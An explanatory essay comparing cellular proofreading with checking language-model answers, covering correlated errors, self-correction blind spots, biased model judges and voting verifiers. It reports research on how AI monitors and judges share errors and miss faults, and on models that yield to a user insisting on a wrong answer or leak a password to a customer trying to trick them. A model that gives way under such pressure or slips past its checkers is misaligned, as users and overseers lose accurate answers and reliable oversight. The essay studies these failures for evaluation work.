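Suppose a new base takes 10 milliseconds to arrive and 1% of the bases added are wrong. The polymerase takes another 10 milliseconds to move on from a correct base, but 10 seconds to move on from a wrong one. Without proofreading, the average is 120 milliseconds per base, of which 100 come from stalls after wrong bases.

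If the polymerase now cuts out the last base at a rate of once per second, whether the base is right or wrong, it loses only about 1% of right bases because it has usually moved on long before the cut. Most wrong bases are still at the end of the strand when the cut happens. The average time falls to 29 milliseconds, and the error rate falls from 1% to 0.09%.

If it cuts 1,000 times per second instead, the error rate falls to about 0.001%, but the average time returns to roughly 120 milliseconds. The polymerase now discards ten correct bases for each one it keeps. In this example, a little proofreading improves both speed and accuracy, but a lot of it brings back the usual trade-off between them.

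### A free improvement that enzymes have nearly used up

Yang and Dill (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design*, more broadly challenge the idea that greater accuracy requires less speed or more fuel. They argue that speed, error and energy use conflict only when an enzyme reaches its kinetic capacity, meaning that some step cannot go any faster. For example, every right molecule has to bind before the enzyme can keep or discard it. If binding is already at its limit, each right molecule the enzyme discards takes the place of one it could have added to the product. Below that limit, an enzyme could improve on all three measures at once.

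They applied the theory to measured reaction rates for the ribosome of *E. coli* and the DNA polymerase of T7, a virus that infects bacteria. Most changes to a single energy barrier made the enzyme faster but also made it use more energy. One change, which they call a "free lunch", improved everything. It raises the barrier to discarding correct molecules, so the enzyme throws away fewer of them.

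The ribosome model of Koslover and colleagues shows why this helps and why the gain is limited. Suppose that, at *x* = 0.1, right carriers fall off half as often in the second test and wrong ones fall off as often as before. The error rate drops slightly, from 0.027% to 0.026%, and futile cycles drop from 0.18 to 0.13 per amino acid. Even if right carriers never fell off in the second test, the ribosome would still go through 0.07 futile cycles per amino acid to remove wrong ones, and its error rate would be about 0.024%.

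Both real enzymes are already close to that point. Yang and Dill find that raising the barrier further would bring almost no benefit, which suggests that evolution has made most of this free improvement.

Their result conflicts less with the earlier trade-offs than it first seems to. Yu and colleagues calculated how much fuel an enzyme needs when its discrimination factors are fixed. An enzyme that holds right molecules longer without also holding wrong ones longer discriminates better, so it unsurprisingly needs less fuel. But an enzyme may not be able to do this when the molecules are very similar.

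Yang and Dill also designed a path along which the polymerase keeps improving on all three measures. Whenever the path reached a traffic limit, they raised that limit tenfold and continued. The calculation shows what an enzyme could do with more capacity, but real enzymes can't always get more. Yu and colleagues point out that carriers already bind to the ribosome nearly as fast as diffusion allows.

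### Better selection without fuel

Conformational proofreading, which Yonatan Savir and Tsvi Tlusty proposed in 2007, can improve selection without using fuel. The binding site doesn't quite fit the right molecule, so the site or the molecule has to bend or stretch before binding. The energy this takes weakens all binding, which can help when the site would otherwise bind both right and wrong molecules too well.

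Suppose that, at the concentrations in the cell, binding lowers the energy by 8 kT for the right molecule and 6 kT for the wrong one. Either one alone would occupy the site more than 99% of the time, so the site barely distinguishes them. If binding also requires a deformation that takes 8 kT, the right molecule occupies the site 50% of the time and the wrong one 12%. If the deformation takes 10 kT, the figures are 12% and 1.8%.

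The discrimination factor has risen from almost 1 to 4.2 and then to 6.6. It cannot exceed e², or about 7.4, because the two molecules still differ by only 2 kT. Conformational proofreading helps a site make full use of its single test, whereas kinetic proofreading uses fuel to add another test. The cell still binds fewer of the right molecules, since a site that is too hard to deform hardly binds anything.

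This may help explain why some molecular machines change shape so much during recognition. RecA, a bacterial protein that searches for matching DNA sequences, increases the distance between bases by about 50% on average. The stretching makes binding harder, but much more so for wrong sequences than for the right one. Savir and Tlusty also calculated which energy changes would best help a ribosome separate right carriers from wrong ones, and the changes measured in bacterial ribosomes had the symmetry they predicted.

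### What mutants and real enzymes show

Bacteria with unusually accurate ribosomes provide direct evidence that greater accuracy can slow protein production. Researchers first isolated such mutants in the 1960s. *D-stem mutation in an essential tRNA increases translation speed* recounts that the mutants grew more slowly because their ribosomes made proteins more slowly. The same study found a mutation in a tRNA, a molecule that carries amino acids to the ribosome, that makes bacteria produce proteins faster but with more errors.

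Some mutations affect one test more than the other. *RNA Cis-Elements Involved in Animal Virus Stop Codon Readthrough* describes changes in the ribosomal protein uS12 that make the ribosome reject more wrong carriers in the second test, after it has split GTP. A change in another protein, uS4, makes wrong carriers fall off less readily in the first test, so more of them reach the GTP-splitting step and errors increase.

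The ordinary ribosome seems to use fuel mainly for speed. Yu and colleagues calculated that it could reach its normal error rate without proofreading if the first test lasted long enough. But with its other reaction rates unchanged, the final step would have to be 700 times slower. Proofreading improves accuracy about 20-fold and lets the ribosome avoid most of that wait, which matters because bacteria can grow only as fast as they make proteins.

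The enzyme that loads isoleucine onto its carrier also uses extra energy to work faster. It goes through 2.6 times as many futile cycles as the minimum for its error rate. These cycles are a small part of its energy use, so its total use is less than 20% above the optimum.

T7 DNA polymerase is closest to the minimum, with only 4.3% more futile cycles than its error rate requires. Yu and colleagues calculate from its reaction rates, not from counts in living cells, that it cuts out about 8 correct nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA) for every 10,000 it keeps. Its error rate in the model is about 1 in 100 million, so it discards roughly 80,000 correct nucleotides for each error that remains. That still adds less than 0.1% to the number of nucleotides it uses.

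In theory, the same polymerase could reduce its error rate another 100-fold, to about 1 in 10 billion. It would then go through about one futile cycle for every nucleotide it added, which would roughly double the energy needed to copy DNA.

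## When does a second check catch what the first one missed?

A cell catches more errors by repeating the same test because the thermal noise is different each time. When a language model judges an answer twice, its judgments can also vary somewhat because models usually choose their words partly by chance, but its training and its reading of the question stay the same. A second judgment is therefore more likely to catch an error that came from chance than one that came from the model's training or its reading of the question.

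If a model drops a digit in a long sum, it probably won't drop the same digit again. This is a scattered error, which a fresh attempt or a fresh reading may avoid. A model that has learned the wrong year for a treaty will write that year and also accept it when asked to check, which is a shared error. Many errors fall in between, such as a mistake that a model makes in seven attempts out of ten.

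### A worked example of repeated checking

The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Five of the wrong ones are shared errors, which the verifier always accepts. The other 15 are scattered errors, and each has a 20% chance of passing any one check. The system keeps an answer only if it passes every check. The table compares a verifier that never rejects a right answer with one that rejects a random 10% of right answers at each check.

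| Checks | Wrong answers left | Error if no right answer is rejected | Right answers left if each check rejects 10% | Error in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20% | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 8.0 | 9.1% | 72 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6.5% | 64.8 | 8.0% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 6.0% | 58.3 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.9% | 47.2 | 9.6% |
| 14 | 5.0 | 5.9% | 18.3 | 21.5% |

With the first verifier, the error rate never falls below 5.9%, because the five shared errors always remain among the 85 accepted answers. With the second, checking more than twice makes the result worse, because each extra check removes 10% of the remaining right answers and none of the shared errors. After 14 checks, the error rate is higher than it was with no checking.

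The second result depends on the verifier rejecting different right answers each time. If it always rejected the same 10% of them, the damage would stop after the first check, and error would settle at 6.5%.

A different check, even a weak one, can do better than repeating the first. Suppose the first verifier checks the answers once and leaves eight wrong ones, and a second verifier then catches half of those, whatever kind of error they contain. The error rate falls to 4.8%, lower than the first verifier could reach alone, however many times it checked.

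A user can't tell from the verdicts alone when repeating the check has stopped working. In the version with no false rejections, 97% of the answers that pass the first check also pass the second, and 99.4% of those pass the third. This near-unanimity doesn't confirm that the answers are right, because the shared errors pass as consistently as the right answers do.

### Errors a model can correct in someone else's words

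A model could correct some of the errors it leaves in its own answer. Tsui showed this by putting identical errors either in the user's message, to which the model replied, or in the model's own unfinished reply, which it could continue. The simplest errors were like "1 + 1 = 3". Tsui planted others in solutions to school mathematics problems and took a third set from solutions that models had actually written.

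The table shows how often models without reasoning training reached the right answer.

| Source of the error | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics, planted | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Solutions written by models | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the "blind spot" as the percentage by which a model's correction rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. The average across 14 models was 64.5%. Since the error was the same in both places, lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

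But the experiment measured whether models would interrupt themselves to correct an error, since nobody asked them to review anything. It doesn't show that they fail to correct 64.5% of their errors in ordinary use. It also couldn't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of where the model was in its reply, because a model answering a user begins a new reply, while a model continuing its own text has often just finished one. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes partly to training text full of corrections.

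Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about what is wrong, so this is good evidence that the models could already make many of these corrections. It is weaker evidence that adding "Wait" would help in practice, because every test item contained an error. When most answers are right, the benefit also depends on how many right answers the model would change to wrong ones.

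Tsui also reduced the blind spot of Llama-3.1-8B by 76.0% by training it on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. On school mathematics, its correction rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for errors in its own reply but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for errors in the user's message. The 76.0% figure somewhat overstates the gain, because the blind spot is calculated from the ratio of the two rates and so shrinks when the model corrects fewer of the user's errors. The result comes from a single small model.

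Planted errors were much easier to correct than natural ones. When three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters saw their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Llama-3.1-8B had corrected 65.2% of the planted school mathematics errors, also shown in a user's message, but it caught only 9.9% of its own errors on one set of mathematics problems and 4.3% on another. Some of these problems were harder than the school mathematics, but when Tsui left out the two hardest sources from the first set, the rate rose only to 12.4%.

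The low figure is a minimum for the share of errors that these models had the knowledge to catch, since another prompt or a second attempt might have exposed more. It also excludes any errors the models noticed before finishing the first answer. Still, it suggests that presenting an answer as someone else's helps a small model catch only a small part of what it misses. A planted error is usually not one that the model would have made, so it is less likely to fall in a gap in the model's knowledge.

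### What a fresh session changes

Opening a new session also removes the conversation that produced the work. Song compared four ways of having Claude Opus 4.6 review work with planted errors. The table's last column, the F1 score, combines the two columns before it.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
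| Twice, in the original session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

Reviewing in a fresh session without the original request clearly beat a second review in the original session (*p* = 0.004) but no other method, and it scored highest in only one of three runs. It scored slightly higher than a single review in the original session, despite finding slightly fewer planted errors, because it reported fewer findings that matched no planted error. Some of those unmatched findings may have been real faults.

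Language also complicates the comparison, because the reviews in the original session were in Korean and the fresh ones were in English. Claude may review better in English, but the scoring program compared the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have scored the English reviews too low.

How much a second check adds depends less on how many errors each review finds than on whether the reviews find different ones. Two reviews that each find 28% of the errors could together find anywhere from 28% to 56%. Song did not track individual errors from one review to the next, but the rates by type of error look similar. The single review and the fresh one found 50% and 48% of the factual errors, but only 18% and 13% of the places where the work didn't suit its intended setting. Removing the old conversation apparently did not make these harder errors easy to find.

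Song also describes using fresh sessions to review a draft of the paper. One session found 15 errors, mostly in the numbers and structure. A later session focused on the references and found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries. The first session had missed all of these. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that giving the second reviewer a different question may matter more than giving it a fresh conversation.

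### Do different checkers fail on different things?

Long before language models, some software engineers proposed that separate teams write the same critical program and that the versions vote, on the assumption that they would fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. They ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different programmers made mistakes there. The result showed that one could not multiply the failure rates to work out how much a second version would help, but it didn't show that a second version was useless.

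Language models also tend to get the same questions wrong, and often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question about Colombian law wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

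A tempting wrong answer would attract people too, so the fact that models choose the same one doesn't prove that they learned the mistake from the same text. But Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models even when their developers differed. Stronger models might therefore make fewer errors but be less useful for checking one another than their accuracy suggests.

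The effect of correlation on a second check follows from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the false-accept rates of two verifiers, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes, where 0 means no correlation. Then:

*share of wrong answers that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))*

Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, both accept 4% of wrong answers, so the second catches 80% of what the first missed. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and the second catches only about half.

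Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of wrong answers that both verifiers accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting both false-accept rates from 20% to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A more accurate second verifier can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true. They used simple classifiers called probes to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so picking a model from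 another family is a poor substitute for measuring the errors of the actual pair.

Correlations between pairs of verifiers don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three verifiers each miss half of all errors, and a quarter of errors get past any given pair. If all three verifiers are independent, an eighth of errors get past all of them. But suppose each error gets past either exactly one verifier or all three, with the four possible cases equally common. Then a quarter of errors get past all three, even though every pair still looks independent.

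Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this kind of joint failure for 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. Chen's explanation is that, as in the worked example, every model fails on some problems and the models fail independently on the others. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a problem that no model can solve.

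Multiple-choice tests can also hide questions that every model would otherwise get wrong, because with only a few options, some model in a large group will usually pick the right one by luck. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right when the format was multiple choice. When the models had to write their own answers, there were 10 questions that no model got right. Models that all fail an open question may still give different wrong answers, though, and a verifier could notice the disagreement.

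### Finding shared errors without an answer key

When two verifiers make the same mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it, but they may still contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A verifier that accepts both must be wrong about one, and this error can be detected without knowing which statement is false. If two verifiers both accept both statements, they must share an error.

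Suppose two verifiers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement, and the contradictions reveal the shared errors. In the other four, at least one verifier accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. Without labels, its verdicts look the same as those of a verifier that judged the pair correctly.

On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. The contradictions were enough to prove an error rate of at least 2% to 11%. Probes trained on both statements of each pair contradicted themselves less, but this mostly made their remaining errors harder to detect. Passing a consistency check is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is reliable, though failing one is useful evidence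 that it isn't.

The researchers also trained a detector to pick out shared errors from the models' internal activity. On familiar data, among the tenth of statements it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of statements chosen at random. Its performance dropped sharply on new datasets. Using both models' activity worked no better than using the better model's alone, and a good probe for truth outperformed the detector, so the best remedy was a more accurate probe.

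### Judges that favour answers like their own

Shared errors also distort comparisons between generators. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This judge accepts a wrong answer that matches its own and rejects a right answer that doesn't. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

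Earlier studies found that models rate their own writing too highly, so people often use a different model as the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether this is enough. Nine models judged other models' written answers without an answer key. The researchers separately measured how similar each judge was to each model it judged, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions and correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

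All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

This bias could come from shared beliefs or from a preference for a familiar style. Goel and colleagues measured similarity using only multiple-choice answers, where style hardly matters, so shared beliefs probably explain part of the bias. But models that agree on facts may also write alike, and the study shows only a correlation. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, replacing one strong judge with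 another removes less of the bias than it used to.

Differences between models can also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. A weaker model can supply something a stronger one lacks, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

### Can many weak verifiers make a strong one?

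If nine judges were each right about 68% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right far more often than any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With independent mistakes, their vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

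Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

*effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)*

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, about one in eleven. Weighting the judges better recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy on any of four datasets, even with access to the right answers.

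People also disagree about the items, and the "right" label was the majority choice of 100 annotators, so some of the supposed errors may be defensible. But disputed labels are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the judges were also worth only two effective votes on a separate test of preferences between answers.

Other researchers have had more success with weak verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, describes Weaver, a system that combines scores from many imperfect judges to pick the best of many candidate answers. Weaver estimates each judge's reliability mostly from how the judges agree and disagree, so it needs few labelled answers. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generating the candidates, it reached about the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

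The two results are compatible. Kohli's judges voted on a fixed set of labels and had one chance to be right on each item. Weaver's judges chose among many attempts at the same question, so they only had to rank one right attempt above the wrong ones, which weak scores can do when the wrong attempts vary. Weaver also measured its gains against a generator's ordinary accuracy, while Kohli compared the panel with its best member.

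Gorbett and colleagues point out that methods for estimating trust from agreement usually assume that verifiers err independently once the true answer is fixed. If several verifiers share an error, their agreement makes them look reliable exactly where they are wrong. On film reviews, one standard method of this kind underestimated, for most pairs of verifiers, how often both accepted the same false statement.

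Adding weaker models to a vote can also make it less accurate than its best member alone. In the test on Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Chen found that a majority vote among three models did worse on average than its best member. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the single best model, but by an average of just 2.7 percentage points.

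### A ceiling on what repeated checks can reveal

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, tries to state the problem of shared errors as a theorem. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let T be whether the answer is right, G the answer itself and S the verifier's score. Z is a hidden variable that records whether the case falls in one of the model's blind spots. The theorem is:

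*what S reveals about T, given G ≤ what Z reveals about T, given G*

It assumes that the verifier's score adds no information about whether the answer is right once G and Z are known. Any information the score provides about correctness must then come through Z, so the score cannot provide more than Z does. The same limit applies to any number of repeated scores.

The worked example satisfies this assumption when there are no false rejections. Let Z record whether an answer is one of the 85 that the verifier always accepts or one of the 15 that it accepts a fifth of the time. Within either group, the verdict gives no further information about correctness. Someone who knew Z perfectly and kept only the 85 would still accept five wrong answers, which gives the 5.9% floor.

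A second check can add information when the first is noisy. Z sets the ceiling on how much information the checks can provide, and one noisy check may fall well short of it. Repetition helps until the verifier's results provide as much information about Z as they can. In the worked example, the second check reduces error from 9.1% to 6.5%. Brilliant argues that repeated acceptances provide no more information than a single one, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

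The theorem also allows self-checking to be worth nothing, but only if the answer itself already reveals everything Z would reveal about whether it is right. Z would normally reveal something, because Brilliant defines a blind spot as a place where the generator is unusually likely to be wrong.

The main weakness is that the bounds depend mostly on the assumption. It rules out a verifier that learns something new by working through the question, as a model can do when it substitutes proposed values into a Boolean formula. Brilliant acknowledges that the bounds are conditional and that many successful systems avoid them by running code or using a proof checker. The theorem is sound, but someone still has to test experimentally whether a given verifier meets its condition.

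A second result is the odds formula in another form. If a verifier accepts 99% of wrong answers, its acceptance provides at most 0.014 bits of evidence that an answer is right, whether or not its errors are related to the generator's.

Brilliant recommends review in a fresh session as a partial remedy, but supports this with informal observations, not a controlled experiment. Song's results back the recommendation only in part. Brilliant also cites the effect of "Wait" as a reason for changing the context. The word greatly increased the number of corrections even though it carries no information about the answer. This counts against the idea of a fixed ceiling, because at least some blind spots depend on the prompt as well as on the model.

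### When generator and verifier share the wrong aim

An answer can also pass every check because the generator and verifier have the same wrong goal. Suppose that on March 15 a user asks for average daily sales "last month", meaning February. The model takes this to mean the past 30 days and calculates the average correctly. A second copy of the model interprets the request the same way, repeats the calculation and approves the result. A calculator would give the same number. This is an error of standard, in which the work meets a goal that the user didn't have.

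When a verifier uses the same mistaken reading of a question as the system it checks, more careful checking can increase the share of wrong answers among those it accepts. Suppose that 30 out of 100 answers follow the intended reading and 70 follow the mistaken one. If the verifier accepts 90% of the answers that fit the mistaken reading and 10% of the others, it accepts 63 wrong answers and three right ones. The share of wrong answers rises from 70% before checking to 95% among those accepted. With a more exact verifier, which accepts 99% of the answers that fit the mistaken reading and 1% of the others, it rises to 99.6%.

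The judges in the study by Kim and colleagues behaved somewhat like this when they marked stronger models down for right answers that differed from their own. The problem there was missing knowledge, but the effect was the same because the judge's answers had become the standard. Kohli's panel may be another case. When all nine judges were wrong, 51% of their wrong labels were "contradiction", though that was the right label for only 16.5% of items. The judges may have defined contradiction more broadly than the human annotators did. If so, adding judges with the same definition would only have confirmed it. Neither study was designed to distinguish a wrong standard from a wrong belief.

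External feedback can fail in the same way. If a model misreads a request and writes tests based on that misreading, a program can pass them without doing what was asked. Brilliant notes that a seemingly external check can fail when its tests don't test the claimed property. Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from one specification, so a mistake in it could have appeared in all 27 programs without causing any disagreement. Cells have a similar limit, since a polymerase that faithfully copies a damaged template passes its own editing test.

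Catching an error of standard requires information about what the user wanted. The system could ask whether "last month" means February, or the user could supply one day's figure and say whether it belongs in the average. A verifier could also write down its own interpretation of the request before seeing the answer, which would expose the mistake if the answer relied on a different interpretation, but another copy of the same model might well interpret the request the same way.

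## Does an AI system pay for accuracy as a cell does?

An AI system that checks its answers uses extra tokens, takes longer, and loses the right answers that its verifier rejects. A cell that proofreads similarly uses extra fuel, takes longer, and loses the correct molecules that it discards. In a cell, the size of these losses depends on a few physical quantities that stay much the same from one molecule to the next, whereas in an AI system it depends on which mistakes the model tends to make.

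### What a check costs

Some checks add very little work. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) ran a computer algebra program alongside three open-weight models as they worked through 2,700 mathematics problems. Whenever a model finished an equation, the program put numbers into both sides and compared the results. If they differed, the system deleted anything the model had written after the faulty line, added a note that the line was wrong, and let the model continue.

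Each check took 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor while the model kept writing. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points for Qwen3-30B, from 62.4% to 68.0%, and by 3.0 and 1.4 points for the other two models. The models used 6% to 7% more tokens, mostly to redo faulty steps. By comparison, reasoning models use 17% to 48% of their tokens on reflections after a first answer.

The program provides external feedback, but it misses many errors. It cannot detect that a model has misread the problem or is calculating correctly from a false premise. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's net gain came from problems that it solved on some attempts and not on others, so the checks mostly removed scattered errors. The note began with "Wait", a word that can prompt corrections by itself. Elimelech and colleagues compared their system only with uninterrupted reasoning, so some of the gain may have come from the interruption.

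A verifier that checks a proof line by line is more likely to reject a correct proof if the proof is long, because it has to pass every line. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calculates that a verifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of correct steps would pass a correct 60-step proof 94% of the time, while one that wrongly flags 1% would pass it only 55% of the time. Length has less effect on wrong proofs, because the verifier only has to be right up to the first error.

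### Why more attempts stop helping

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed why a system that retries after every rejection can reach only limited accuracy, however much computation it uses, if its verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. They had models write many programs for each task in two sets of programming problems and kept the ones that passed the standard tests. They then ran a much larger set of tests to see which of those programs worked.

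Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the standard tests but failed the larger set. For many of these models, even the programs that passed the standard tests were right less often than a single, unchecked answer from GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. More attempts could not close that gap, because each accepted program had the same chance of being wrong.

Their mathematical model shows how extra attempts can do harm. The results below use figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. The model assumes that 58% of the tasks are easy and 42% are hard, and that Llama solves easy ones 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

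| Attempts allowed | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 44.9 points |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 47.2 points |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 46.1 points |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 43.2 points |

Most easy tasks are finished after one attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. By the third attempt, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. If the harm is ten times the good, the system should not attempt the tasks at all.

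In the experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models plotted. With a smaller penalty, the best number was much higher for some model families, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Researchers have since looked for ways to raise this ceiling or reach it with less computation. *T1* (2025) proves, for a simple case in which the generator is right half the time, that a verifier that rejects more wrong answers always improves the choice among several attempts. If the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, accuracy approaches 80% as the number of attempts grows. Accepting only 5% of wrong answers would raise that limit to 94%. *T1* uses external tools to filter out wrong answers.

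Verification can still be a good use of computation despite a ceiling. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that methods with some signal of correctness make better use of added computation than methods without one. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that verifiers that only output a score, which can take little computation, were more practical on realistic compute budgets than ones that write out their reasoning. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the best interval between checks varied with the generator, the difficulty of the task and the compute budget, which makes it harder to set in advance.

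### Voting until enough checkers approve

Having the verifier vote several times can lower the false-accept rate. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) had a model produce a response, which *n* copies of a checker then judged separately. If fewer than *k* copies approved, the system discarded the response and generated a new one.

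Let *b* be the share of bad responses, and let *B* and *G* be the chances that a bad and a good response get at least *k* approvals. If one check costs *c* times as much as one response, then:

*failure rate = bB ÷ [bB + (1 − b)G]*

*cost per accepted response = (1 + nc) ÷ [bB + (1 − b)G]*

Compute is measured in multiples of what a single unchecked response uses. With a well-chosen *k*, *B* shrinks exponentially as *n* grows while *G* stays close to 1, so each fixed increase in compute cuts the failure rate by a constant factor.

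They tried this on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a problem about a quadratic equation, a user then insisted on a wrong answer, and the model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 pilot runs. In the second, GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a customer trying to trick it, and it leaked information in 11 of 50 runs. They estimated how often checkers would approve each pilot response and projected the results to larger panels of checkers. Each tenfold reduction in failures would add about 10 times the cost of an unchecked response on the first task and 13 times on the second. Reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as no checking on the first task and 160 times as much on the second.

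These projections assume that some good response has a higher approval rate than every bad one. Otherwise, the method can't drive failures towards zero. Each checker starts fresh from the same text, so votes on a given response are independent. Adding votes therefore gives a more precise estimate of that response's approval rate but doesn't change the rate itself.

Suppose that 37 of 100 responses are right, and 73% of checkers approve each of them. Another 62 are wrong, and 21% of checkers approve each of those. The last one is also wrong, but so persuasive that 80% approve it. A huge panel that requires half the votes would accept the 37 right responses and the persuasive wrong one, so 2.6% of the responses it accepted would be wrong. If it required 75%, it would accept only the persuasive wrong one. A pilot of 50 or 100 responses could easily contain no such error, so it cannot support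 a failure rate of one in a trillion.

The experiments used panels of six. On the mathematics problem, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong, close to the predictions, and each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predictions match what its formula gives for three.)

The panel did worse on the password task than the 3.2% failure rate suggests. It rejected 137 of 1,137 responses, only one of them wrongly, and 32 of the 1,000 it accepted were unsafe. It therefore accepted 19% of the 168 unsafe responses. In the pilot, single checkers had accepted 18%. If every unsafe response had been equally convincing, requiring three approvals should have reduced that 18% to 8%. The extra votes mainly kept good responses from being rejected, raising the true-accept rate from 95% to 99.9%. The pilot contained only 11 unsafe responses,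 so the comparison is rough, but the result is what one would expect if some leaks fooled most of the checkers.

The checkers on a panel can all vote at once, which keeps the delay short, or vote one at a time until the outcome is certain, which takes longer but needs fewer checks.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when a task consists of small steps on which the model rarely makes the same mistake twice. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that erred once in 1,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

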